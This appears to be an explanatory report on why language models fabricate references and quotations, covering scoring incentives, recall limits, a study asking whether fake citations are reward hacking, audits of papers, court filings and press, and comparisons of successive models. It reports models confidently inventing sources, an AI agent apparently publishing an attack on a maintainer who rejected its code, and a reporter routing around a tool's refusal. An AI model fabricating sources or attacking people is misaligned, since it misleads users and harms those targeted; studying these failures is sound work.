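The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only which behaviour earns the most points, not how much those points influence the way developers train models. Claude 3 Haiku declined most of SimpleQA's questions and GPT-4o almost none, although their developers were competing on many of the same benchmarks. Scoring can't be the whole explanation if companies under similar pressure trained models that behaved so differently. The rise in false answers from o1 to o3 is consistent with the argument, but OpenAI had not found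 the cause of the increase when it released o3.

Penalties also help only if a model can estimate its own chance of being right, and the models in the SimpleQA study overstated theirs. The threshold is partly arbitrary, and the researchers concede that the ideal penalty would depend on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies by use. Their three categories leave out degrees of error, though most of the faulty references in Niimi's test were partly right.

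The AA-Omniscience benchmark already penalises wrong answers, and most of GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5 on it came from greater knowledge rather than more abstention.

Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing useful.

### Exact words and the gist

Many different sentences could correctly summarise Orgel and Crick's view that much DNA was little better than junk, but a quotation has only one correct wording. A model can therefore learn a scientist's opinion well and still get the quotation wrong.

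If a model recalled each word of a passage with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others, it would get a 10-word quotation exactly right 82% of the time, a 30-word quotation 55% of the time and a 100-word passage 13% of the time. Real models don't recall words independently. They have memorised some famous passages whole, and one wrong word makes the original continuation less likely.

Prediction also favours common wording over rare wording. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computing papers and asked for full references, repeating the test three times. When the model relied on web search, 6.7% of its references contained wrong details. Some were plausible substitutes, such as the more common name Manal Abu Hammad for Ma'mon Abu Hammad. The same tendency might explain some of the reworded quotations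 in the broadcasters' tests.

In Szeider's test, no reference had wrong details when the model searched a bibliographic database instead of the web. The share of completely correct references was 28% with web search, 47% when the model wrote out the references from the database results, and 83% when software copied the records directly. Most of the remaining failures were references to the wrong paper, usually because the description fitted more than one.

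A model that is given the source text does not have to recall it. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to make errors about a document it has been given, because software can check the output against the document. This fits the test with clinical guidelines, in which most models copied quotations almost perfectly.

### Signs that a reference is fabricated

A model that has learned about a paper should name the same authors each time someone asks. Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, used this idea to detect fabricated references without outside sources. They asked models direct or indirect questions about each reference and checked whether the answers agreed. The models, including GPT-4, often gave inconsistent authors for fabricated references and correct authors for real ones. According to Szeider, the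 checks reduced the false discovery rate (the share of accepted references that are false) by 20–30%.

That is useful but leaves most of the false references in place. A model can repeat the same invented authors, and it can give inconsistent authors for a real paper it has barely learned.

*GhostCite* (2026) reports a similar difference when researchers repeated the same request for references many times. On a scale from 0 (no repetition) to 1 (the same papers every time), real references averaged 0.58 and fabricated ones 0.23. The references that recurred most often were to landmark papers, which is consistent with the evidence on rare facts.

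Agrawal and colleagues write that a model can in a sense be said to "know" when it is hallucinating. A more cautious claim is that its answers contain information about which references are false, but the model doesn't reliably use that information to decline to give them.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studying the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a possible reason why models fabricate. By default, the model declined to answer questions about people, but a familiar name activated a "known entity" signal that suppressed this default. This could happen even if the model hadn't learned the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper by other people. Strengthening or weakening these signals changed whether the model answered, so the evidence is causal, but it comes from one model and a small number of examples.

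This mechanism would help explain why so many fabricated references name real researchers in the right field. A familiar surname may be enough to trigger an answer even when the model has learned nothing about the paper.

### Whether post-training rewards fake citations

Some post-training rewards a model for answers that people prefer, or that a program trained on people's choices scores highly. This training might reward fabrication, because a rater who doesn't look up the references can't tell a fabricated one from a real one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this idea in a pre-registered study, with the hypotheses and planned analysis on public record before any model answered a question.

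The main part of the study tested three open models at four stages of training: as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers), after training on people's preferences, and at final release. Each of the twelve versions answered 900 questions on American case law, medicine and other academic research, under four prompts.

A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about obscure but real works with between two and 49 citations, and a third were about works that don't exist. Naboulsi reasoned that a model that fabricates only because it can't recall a work should behave much the same on obscure and non-existent works. If post-training rewarded fabrication, the rate should rise most steeply for obscure works, where a correct citation exists but the model is unlikely to have memorised it.

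The fabrication rate rose steeply with post-training. On questions about obscure works, the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation went from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final releases. The rise was predicted to be steeper for obscure works than for well-known ones, but it was not significantly steeper. Naboulsi later added three more versions, which gave the study more power to detect this difference, but again did not find it.

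Most of the increase had already appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which teaches by imitation and comes before the preference stage. This counts against the idea that rewards cause fabrication.

The low rate for base models is also misleading, because a model that rarely cites anything has few chances to fabricate a citation. The base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final release.

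The prompt affected fabrication more than the kind of question did. When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for at least two citations, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%, so length explains less than half of the increase. The three original base models fabricated less when asked for citations, mostly because they stopped citing. A fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more, much as the post-trained models did.

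A different instruction, which said that expressing uncertainty was allowed and was better than giving a wrong citation, reduced the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%.

Naboulsi also tested what a careless rater might reward, using a simple program that scored answers on the number and form of their citations without checking whether the citations existed. The program scored a post-trained model's answer above a base model's in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52%, close to chance, when the two answers had the same number of citations, so the score mostly reflected quantity. Training on such a score could encourage fabrication, but the study doesn't show that any developer used one.

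Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". The results could be explained about as well by post-trained models following instructions more closely, since a model asked for two citations may make up two if it can recall none. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to train the same model with different rewards and compare the results.

The percentages are rough, because another language model with web access judged most of the citations. In a sample that Naboulsi alone labelled by hand, it caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. The tested models had between 8 billion and 72 billion parameters and did not include the closed models that most people use, so the rates may not apply to those closed models.

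In a final experiment, a simple classifier trained on the smallest model's internal activity distinguished fabricated from real citations with a score of 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on true and false general statements scored 0.947 on such statements but only 0.434 on the citations, no better than chance. This is modest evidence that fabricated references are a separate failure from false claims in general. But the experiment used a compressed copy of one model, and the two classifiers may have learned different formats as well as different kinds of falsehood.

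### Which explanation fits which failure

A model can copy a common mistake from its training text or from a page that a search retrieves. Better recall won't remove these errors and may make them more frequent. Post-training can correct the ones that raters recognise, so a model could stop repeating superstitions about mirrors but still repeat an error that only specialists would notice.

A model fabricates a reference only when it fails to recall a suitable paper and answers anyway. Rarity in the training data and limited model capacity explain the failed recall well, but why the model still answers is less settled. Scoring that favours guesses, compliance with a request for sources and the known-entity signal are all plausible causes, and more than one may contribute.

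A model usually corrupts a reference because it has learned the title but not the rarer details. The studies of how often facts appear in training text explain this better than the theorem about facts that appear only once.

Invented quotations, like fabricated references, occur when a model recalls a source poorly and fails to decline the request. Quotations are harder to recall exactly than titles because more words have to be right. If a user asks for a quotation in which Crick calls all non-coding DNA junk, even a model that could recall every word he published would still have to reply that he never called it that.

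## Fabricated references and quotations in published papers, courts and the press, 2023 to 2026

### Court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief in a Manhattan federal court in 2023 that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the judge asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written, including invented quotations from judges. Charlotin, in the public database *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts ten fabricated cases in *Mata*. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers on 22 June 2023. Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which appeals courts have since repeated to other lawyers.

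Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began the database in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on the problem. It had 116 cases from 12 countries by 25 May (Willison, 2025). By the end of December it had 712, about 90% of them decided that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports the latest worldwide count, 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

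The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. He largely credits better models and tools, but some of the decline may be due to delays in recording cases. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years if they cover the whole database. That is over 230 more than the database held at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found many older cases since then. He will probably find more from 2026 too, but the fourth-quarter figure is so far below the others that delays seem unlikely to explain the whole drop.

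A court case also enters the database only if somebody notices the false citation and a court writes about it. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a broader analysis of millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. Roughly 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before chatbots, and the researchers detected no spike.

This doesn't contradict Charlotin's count. If chatbots added fabricated cases equal to 0.2% of all citations, for example, the defective share would rise only from 6.0% to 6.2%, which would be easy to miss. Sobel, Liu and Park also found it very hard to tell a chatbot's inventions from human mistakes at this scale. They argue that the two do not differ in form, so courts should treat a bad citation the same way whether a person or a chatbot produced it.

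### An audit of 111 million references

Scientific papers are easier to audit than court filings because several large indexes cover most of the literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed journal articles.

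The researchers' software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from the Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex catalogues. It accepted small differences in wording and matched 95.1% of references. Most of the rest were not fabricated. Some were websites or other non-academic sources, and the software had misread the titles of others. A language model, GPT-4o mini, removed the non-academic items, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again and repeating the search cut it to 1.54%. The team then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

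Some real references still had no match after all this. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not label any single reference as fabricated. They measured the unmatched share before chatbots came into use, which was fairly stable through late 2022, and counted only the later excess. If 1.0% of references had been unmatched before and 1.3% were unmatched now, the estimate would be 0.3%. (These two percentages are made up.)

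| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

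The PubMed Central papers are a random tenth of the recent articles there, and Zhao and colleagues evidently scaled the monthly number up to the whole archive. The scaled number makes up nearly two-thirds of the August total. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year.

They consider this figure conservative. They checked only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors would pass. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, even without a record of the work itself. A fabricated reference that had spread from paper to paper could therefore count as real. The number of Google Scholar entries that are cited but not linked to any publication has grown steeply since 2024.

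On the other hand, any other change after 2022 that made genuine references harder to match would also have increased the excess. The best evidence that chatbots caused most of it is that the estimated rate was higher in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). Individual papers with more of those signs also had higher rates.

The share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. The typical affected paper has one or two bad entries in an otherwise sound list, a pattern that a few reckless authors could not have produced. SSRN is a partial exception, because its share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by 2 points.

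Last authors on affected papers, often the senior researchers, had published less before 2023 than those on similar papers without unmatched references. The gap was 62% on arXiv and 27% in PubMed Central. It had closed by 2025 because the less experienced authors had increased their output much faster. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of unmatched references than papers by large teams.

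### Who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues looked up the author names in fabricated references from arXiv papers. These names were 22% less likely than those in real references to match any researcher's profile, so some of the authors were invented along with the titles. When the names did match, the researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. Men's names were also 6.4 percentage points more common, though the team treats this result as only suggestive.

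Prominent researchers' names appear in more of the training text, which probably explains most of this. It also fits the finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku that a familiar name can trigger an answer even when the model lacks information about that person's work.

Even the real references in affected papers favoured prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues suspect that chatbots suggested many of these references too. Alemohammad and colleagues found a similar preference when models chose from a fixed list of real papers. But inexperienced authors might cite famous researchers more often even without a chatbot, and the comparison between affected papers and others matched them by date, field and number of references, not by the authors' experience.

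### The *Lancet* audit

Maxim Topaz, who also led the test of 26 models, published a second audit with four colleagues in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered 2.47 million articles that PubMed Central made freely available between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the team tried to identify each fabricated reference individually. For each reference, software fetched the record for its identifier and compared it with the details in the paper. If they disagreed, the software applied several filters to remove false alarms and then searched four databases for the title. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the databases contained its title, and as an ordinary error if the title was real but the identifier was wrong.

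The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025, then to one in 277 for the part of 2026 that the audit covered, about seven weeks. The widely reported twelvefold rise is the increase in fabricated references per 10,000 papers, from four in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. The figure for early 2026 was 56.9, so growth may have slowed, though seven weeks is too short to tell.

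As in the larger audit, most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. The worst example, a paper on a urological operation, had 18 fabricated references among the 30 that the team checked. All 18 were on the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers. Two authors in one surgical journal shared 11 papers that together contained 15 fabricated references, a pattern that suggested a paper mill.

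The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of these papers by the time of the audit, which means they had acted on about 45. Some of the fabricated references had already reached other articles, including systematic reviews that doctors use to decide on treatment.

### Why the two audits differ twentyfold

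The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for late 2025. It checked about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of the checked references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27% for PubMed Central in August 2025, about 20 times as high.

Much of the gap probably comes from references without a PubMed identifier (PMID). According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), Topaz's team checked only the 97.1 million references that had a PMID, out of 125.6 million. Publishers often add the PMID by looking the reference up in PubMed, and a lookup for a paper that doesn't exist should find nothing, so the excluded 23% probably contains many of the fabricated references.

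By a rough calculation, this could explain nearly the whole difference. The papers in the *Lancet* audit had about 51 references each, so 10,000 of them would contain about 1,370 fabricated references at the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated. The audit found 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. If it caught every fabricated reference with a PMID, the other 1,320 or so would be among about 115,000 references without one. About 1.1% of those would have to be fabricated, which is high but quite possible. Checking a sample of the excluded references by hand would settle the question.

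The two figures also differ because the studies counted differently. An estimated 91% of the references that the *Lancet* audit labelled as fabricated really were, but Practical Neurology notes that the team did not measure how many it missed. The team used strict filters to avoid accusing authors wrongly, and such filters usually miss some fabrications. Zhao and colleagues did not accuse anyone, so they could count everything above the old baseline, though their total may include some real works with badly garbled titles. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, and the larger one as a less certain estimate of the total.

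Both audits found that fabricated references began to rise most sharply in mid-2024. Chatbots had come into wide use in 2023, and Topaz's team attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. That can't be the full explanation, because preprints appear much faster and their rates of fabricated references also rose most steeply from 2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest the cause was new AI search and research tools that generate citations automatically. If they are right, tools intended to reduce fabrication may have led to more fabricated references in published papers by making chatbot references more convenient to use.

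### Papers at language-processing conferences

Fabricated references also appear in papers by researchers who build language models. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. They used software to search for the titles of references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, then checked the unmatched ones by hand.

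Sakai and colleagues found at least one fabricated reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, an increase from 0.28% to 2.59% of papers. The rate at EMNLP 2025, the most recent meeting, was 3.7%. Reviewers had accepted 105 of its 154 affected papers for the main conference or its companion volume, so fabricated references were not confined to workshops. Sakai and colleagues also counted a reference as fabricated if it resembled a real paper but got at least two key details wrong, so their total includes some corrupted references.

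### Invented quotations in an Australian government report

None of these audits covers quotations, so the evidence on invented quotations in print comes from individual cases.

In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a review of the system that Australia uses to automate welfare penalties. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom-of-information law include a journalist's list of errors in the review. The review quoted a statement by "Justice Davis" in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about welfare debts, beginning "The burden rests on the decision-maker to be satisfied on the evidence". The judge was Justice Davies, and her orders in the case contain neither those words nor the paragraphs the review cited, 25 and 26. In three places, the review's reference for *Amato* led to an unrelated migration case. The review also gave the wrong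 paragraph number for a genuine quotation.

The department's staff then checked the review's references one by one. They could not find a social policy journal article that the review attributed to Peter Whiteford. The review had also swapped the first names of two accounting researchers it cited, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Michael Alles.

On 1 July, before publication, an official sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues", including three footnote links that led to error pages. Links often break for innocent reasons, but a dead link can also be a sign of a fabricated reference.

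According to BusinessNow's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian Government*, the academic Chris Rudge first noticed the errors, and the review contained more than a dozen fake references. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used tools based on GPT-4o, which makes the model the most likely source of the quotation but does not prove it. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the changes of 26 September as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The department posted a further corrected version on 3 February 2026.

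Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, according to *Deloitte to refund government over AI errors* in Information Age. The refund came to A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a press release by the Australian Greens political party, which cites a Senate hearing.

### Invented quotations in the press

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a popular programming library. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an AI agent, which then apparently published an attack on him. The article quoted him as writing on his blog that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the sentence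 is not in the blog, and that Shambaugh said he had never written it or spoken to Ars Technica. The site withdrew the article, and its editor apologised on 15 February for publishing "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool".

TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) reports the explanation given by Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible. Working in bed with a fever, he used an AI tool to extract exact quotations from the blog. The tool refused because the post mentioned harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, which he mistook for Shambaugh's own words and did not check against the original. Ars Technica later fired him.

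If this account is right, the case is weak evidence of how accurately ChatGPT quotes, because Edwards had not asked it for quotations at that point. A chatbot can reasonably paraphrase, and the paraphrase became an invented quotation when someone put quotation marks around it. A text search of the blog would have caught the mistake, but nobody ran one, although the site had covered AI errors for years.

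Staff at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, have found many false quotations attributed to them. In September 2025 EFF described one that the site WinBuzzer had attributed to staff member Corynne McSherry. The link led to an article she had never written, and the same journalist reused the quotation in two more stories. When EFF complained, he replied that it "must be a case of AI slop". He had used AI tools for research and citations and thought he had been checking their output. Another site, the Arabian Post, quoted a Linh Nguyen of EFF, who seems never to have existed.

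In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported that the site News-USA Today had quoted five non-existent EFF staff members within two months. After the foundation tried to contact the site, News-USA Today published a story quoting an executive director who doesn't exist either. The foundation does not know whether AI wrote these stories, and a person could easily make up such sources. The WinBuzzer case is better evidence about chatbots because WinBuzzer's editor admitted using AI.

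### What publishers, courts and arXiv do about it

The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that arXiv has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors. Its moderators were already rejecting some papers with fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that about 2.2% of their references were fabricated in August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators were not looking for false references, so the papers they rejected probably had other faults too. An estimated 78.8% of fabricated references still got past moderation.

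Peer review removed even fewer fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the journals that later published them, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. The true share is slightly lower if that figure includes real references that merely failed to match, since editors had no reason to remove those. Among PubMed Central journals, the top tenth by impact had clearly lower rates of fabricated references and the bottom tenth had higher rates, but impact made no consistent difference in between.

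Topaz's team wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to go back over articles already in print. Sakai and colleagues also favour automatic checks, preferably by the authors before they submit a paper, but their results show why software should not decide alone. Of the 2,950 papers their software flagged, only 295 had a fabricated reference. The software was right about 5% of papers with one flagged reference and 77% of papers with four or more, but counting only papers with at least four flags would have caught just a fifth of the affected papers. People will still need to check the flagged references, much as Ali and Elawady recommend for student work.

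Sakai and colleagues also oppose automatic penalties. Some authors copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a chatbot themselves. They are still responsible for checking their references, but this error is different from pasting in references from a chatbot.

American courts can fine or otherwise sanction lawyers for fabricated citations, and some now require checks in advance. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule requiring verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". Hicks describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database, though it shows only whether a case exists.

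There is little evidence yet that any of these measures work. Zhao and colleagues checked references up to August 2025, probably before arXiv's sanctions, and the biomedical rate was still rising in early 2026. According to the title of a 2026 paper by He and Bu, which Zhao and colleagues cite, journals' AI policies "fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing". That is a related but different problem, since an author can use a chatbot to improve the prose and still check every reference. The fall in court cases is more encouraging. Sanctions may have contributed to it, but better tools and delays in recording cases could also explain it.

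### Why rising contamination doesn't show that models got worse

The number of fabricated references in print depends on how often models fabricate references, how many references authors take from models, and how many of those the authors and reviewers check. Suppose authors took 1% of their references from a chatbot without checking them, and 40% of those were fabricated. Then 0.4% of all published references would be fabricated. If authors later took 10% of their references from a chatbot that fabricated only 10% of the time, still without checking them, the published share would rise to 1%, even though the new chatbot fabricated references a quarter as often.

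The estimate of 0.27% for PubMed Central is compatible with either a poor model or a fairly good one. If models fabricated 20% of references, as GPT-4o did in mental health, about 1.4% of all published references would have to come from a model unchecked. At the 7% reported for ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic guidelines, the share would have to be about 3.9%. We can't tell from the published rate alone which fabrication rate is closer, and authors used many different models for many kinds of request.

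The papers also lag behind the models. An article published in early 2026 may include references that an author collected in 2024, perhaps from a free chatbot that was already out of date. Zhao and colleagues observe that fabricated references kept increasing despite better reasoning and web search. That is a fair description of published papers, but it does not measure how often newer models fabricate references.

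The same caution applies when the court figures fall. Lawyers' use of AI has grown. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If false citations really fell while use grew, that would mean models had improved, people were checking more carefully, or both. To tell which, researchers have to give successive models the same prompts and check the references before anyone has corrected them.

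## The same prompts put to successive models, 2026

GPT-3.5's fabrication rate ranges from 25% to 78% across studies. A newer model's rate therefore means little unless someone has given an older model the same prompts and judged both by the same rules. In 2026, researchers published several such comparisons, on legal citations, biomedical references, mathematics and software.

A small change in a prompt's wording can affect how often a model fabricates citations. Son, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, gave 500 research-level mathematics problems to one of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3-30B, with and without an instruction to make a real attempt and name any steps it could not resolve. The instruction cut the share of responses with a fabricated citation from 38% to 7%. If the researchers had also changed the model, they could not have known which change caused the drop.

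The same request can affect two models differently, as Naboulsi found when asking base and post-trained models for citations. Comparisons that use identical prompts are therefore not perfectly fair, because the gap between two models can depend on the prompt.

### Legal citations from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They collected court filings with AI-fabricated citations and reconstructed prompts that might have produced them. In one prompt, the user asks for an objection on behalf of a plaintiff who cannot afford the court fees, lists the facts and tells the model to cite relevant cases. Each model received the same 92 prompts. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations in total, or about 11 per document.

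The team looked up every citation in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and in Westlaw, a commercial one. A citation failed if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page given. For example, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" with the volume and page of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Some of these failures would count as corrupted references in other studies. The check did not cover whether a case supported the argument.

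About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models failed. The failure rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

The choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it either. Every prompt came from a filing in which a chatbot had already failed, so the set should be hardest for the models in use at the time. That should have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because it was ChatGPT's default for much of 2024 and 2025. The cases GPT-5.1 cited don't easily explain it, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases. Later decisions had cited the typical case from one GPT-4o version only 105 times, compared with more than 500 times for GPT-3.5.

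Newer models also gave more citations per document. The number of fabricated citations in a document is, on average, the fabrication rate times the number of citations. Suppose GPT-4o gave 10 citations per document and GPT-5.1 gave 15. (These two counts are made up.)

- GPT-4o: 0.0123 × 10 = 0.12 fabricated citations per document, or one in every eight documents
- GPT-5.1: 0.0657 × 15 = 0.99, or about one in every document

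The fabrication rate rose about fivefold, but a reader would have to find eight times as many fabricated citations. GPT-5.1 would still have to give nearly four times as many citations per document as GPT-3.5 to produce as many fabricated ones.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models can catch false quotations. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and had a model replace one or two words in some of the quotations with synonyms. For example, "specifically falls within those carve-outs" became "specifically resides within those exclusions". Many of the altered quotations in the broadcasters' tests of news chatbots had changes of this kind. GPT-5, which could search court databases and read the opinions, caught 95.2% of the changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78.6%, and Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B caught 31.0%.

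GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error of any kind. For Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, the figure was 76%, but the model caught only 71.7% of the false quotations. The models also found a few mistakes by human lawyers, one of whom had quoted "jurisdiction over all" where the opinion has "jurisdiction of all". The test measures how well a model checks quotations against a source, so it doesn't show whether successive models invent quotations more or less often.

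### Twenty-six models on the same biomedical passages

Topaz and colleagues made a broader comparison in biomedicine. They took 69 passages from published papers in ten fields, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models from eight developers to supply it in full. The oldest model dates from March 2023 and the newest from May 2026. None could search the web. The team ran the tests in April and July 2026 and obtained 24,518 usable responses, which they sorted into four categories:

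- verifiable: the title belongs to a real paper, and the PMID or DOI leads to it
- partial match: the title is real, but no identifier leads to the paper
- fabricated: none of the four indexes contains the title
- declined: the model refused to give a reference

A verifiable reference counted as correct in every field if its journal, year and authors were also right. The model did not have to name the paper the researchers had removed.

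Overall, the models fabricated a reference in 55.4% of their responses and got every field right in 14.9%. The five models released in 2026 fabricated a reference in 35.3% and got every field right in 31.8%. These averages depend heavily on which models the researchers included. One of the five, Mistral Small, fabricated a reference in 71.4% of its responses and produced about half of the group's fabricated references. Without it, the group's fabrication rate is about 24%.

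Comparisons within one company's models are more informative.

| Model | Released | Fabricated | Declined | Verifiable | Authors correct, out of verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 61.2% | 0.1% | 24.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 38.1% | 0.1% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 36.4% | 0.5% | 52.3% | 59.7% |
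| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14.5% | 0.2% | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 53.5% | 0.0% | 35.4% | 57.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 32.7% | 14.9% | 34.3% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13.0% | 2.6% | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 18.5% | 0.3% | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 10.2% | 52.1% | 34.8% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 33.6% | 0.1% | 51.1% | 46.0% |
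| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 45.4% | 21.6% |

The fabrication rate of OpenAI's main models fell by 25 percentage points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, barely changed for the next 19 months, then fell by more than half with GPT-5.5. The period of little change fits the legal results, in which no later model up to GPT-5.1 beat the mid-2024 GPT-4o. The legal test ended before GPT-5.5, so its results don't cover the latest improvement.

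The share of references that a writer could use without corrections rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, while the fabrication rate stayed the same. Multiplying the last two columns gives an upper limit on the share of all responses that were correct in every field, since the journal or year could still be wrong. The limit is 13% for GPT-3.5, 14% for GPT-4o, 25% for GPT-4.1 and 31% for GPT-5.2. It rose little from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o because GPT-4o gave almost twice as many verifiable references but got the authors right much less often. For GPT-5.5, Topaz and colleagues report an actual share of 48.1%.

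Progress was less clear at other companies. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated far less than Claude 3 Haiku, but it declined more prompts and gave more partial matches, not more verifiable references. DeepSeek's later model fabricated more than its earlier one. Whenever a company supplied models of different sizes, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references, so comparing an old large model with a new small one can make the company's models seem to have got worse.

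These rates may be higher than in ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the published paper contained a fabricated reference, perhaps in some cases because no real paper made the point. The prompts also insisted on full details. Both factors should affect every model, so they matter more for the rates themselves than for comparisons between models.

### A real first author with invented coauthors

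Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave verifiable references about equally often, but every field was correct in 54.6% of Opus's responses, the best result of any model, and in 19.9% of Sonnet's. Almost all of the difference was in how often they named the right authors. Across all the models, verifiable references had the right journal 97% of the time and the right year 96% of the time, but the right authors only 52% of the time.

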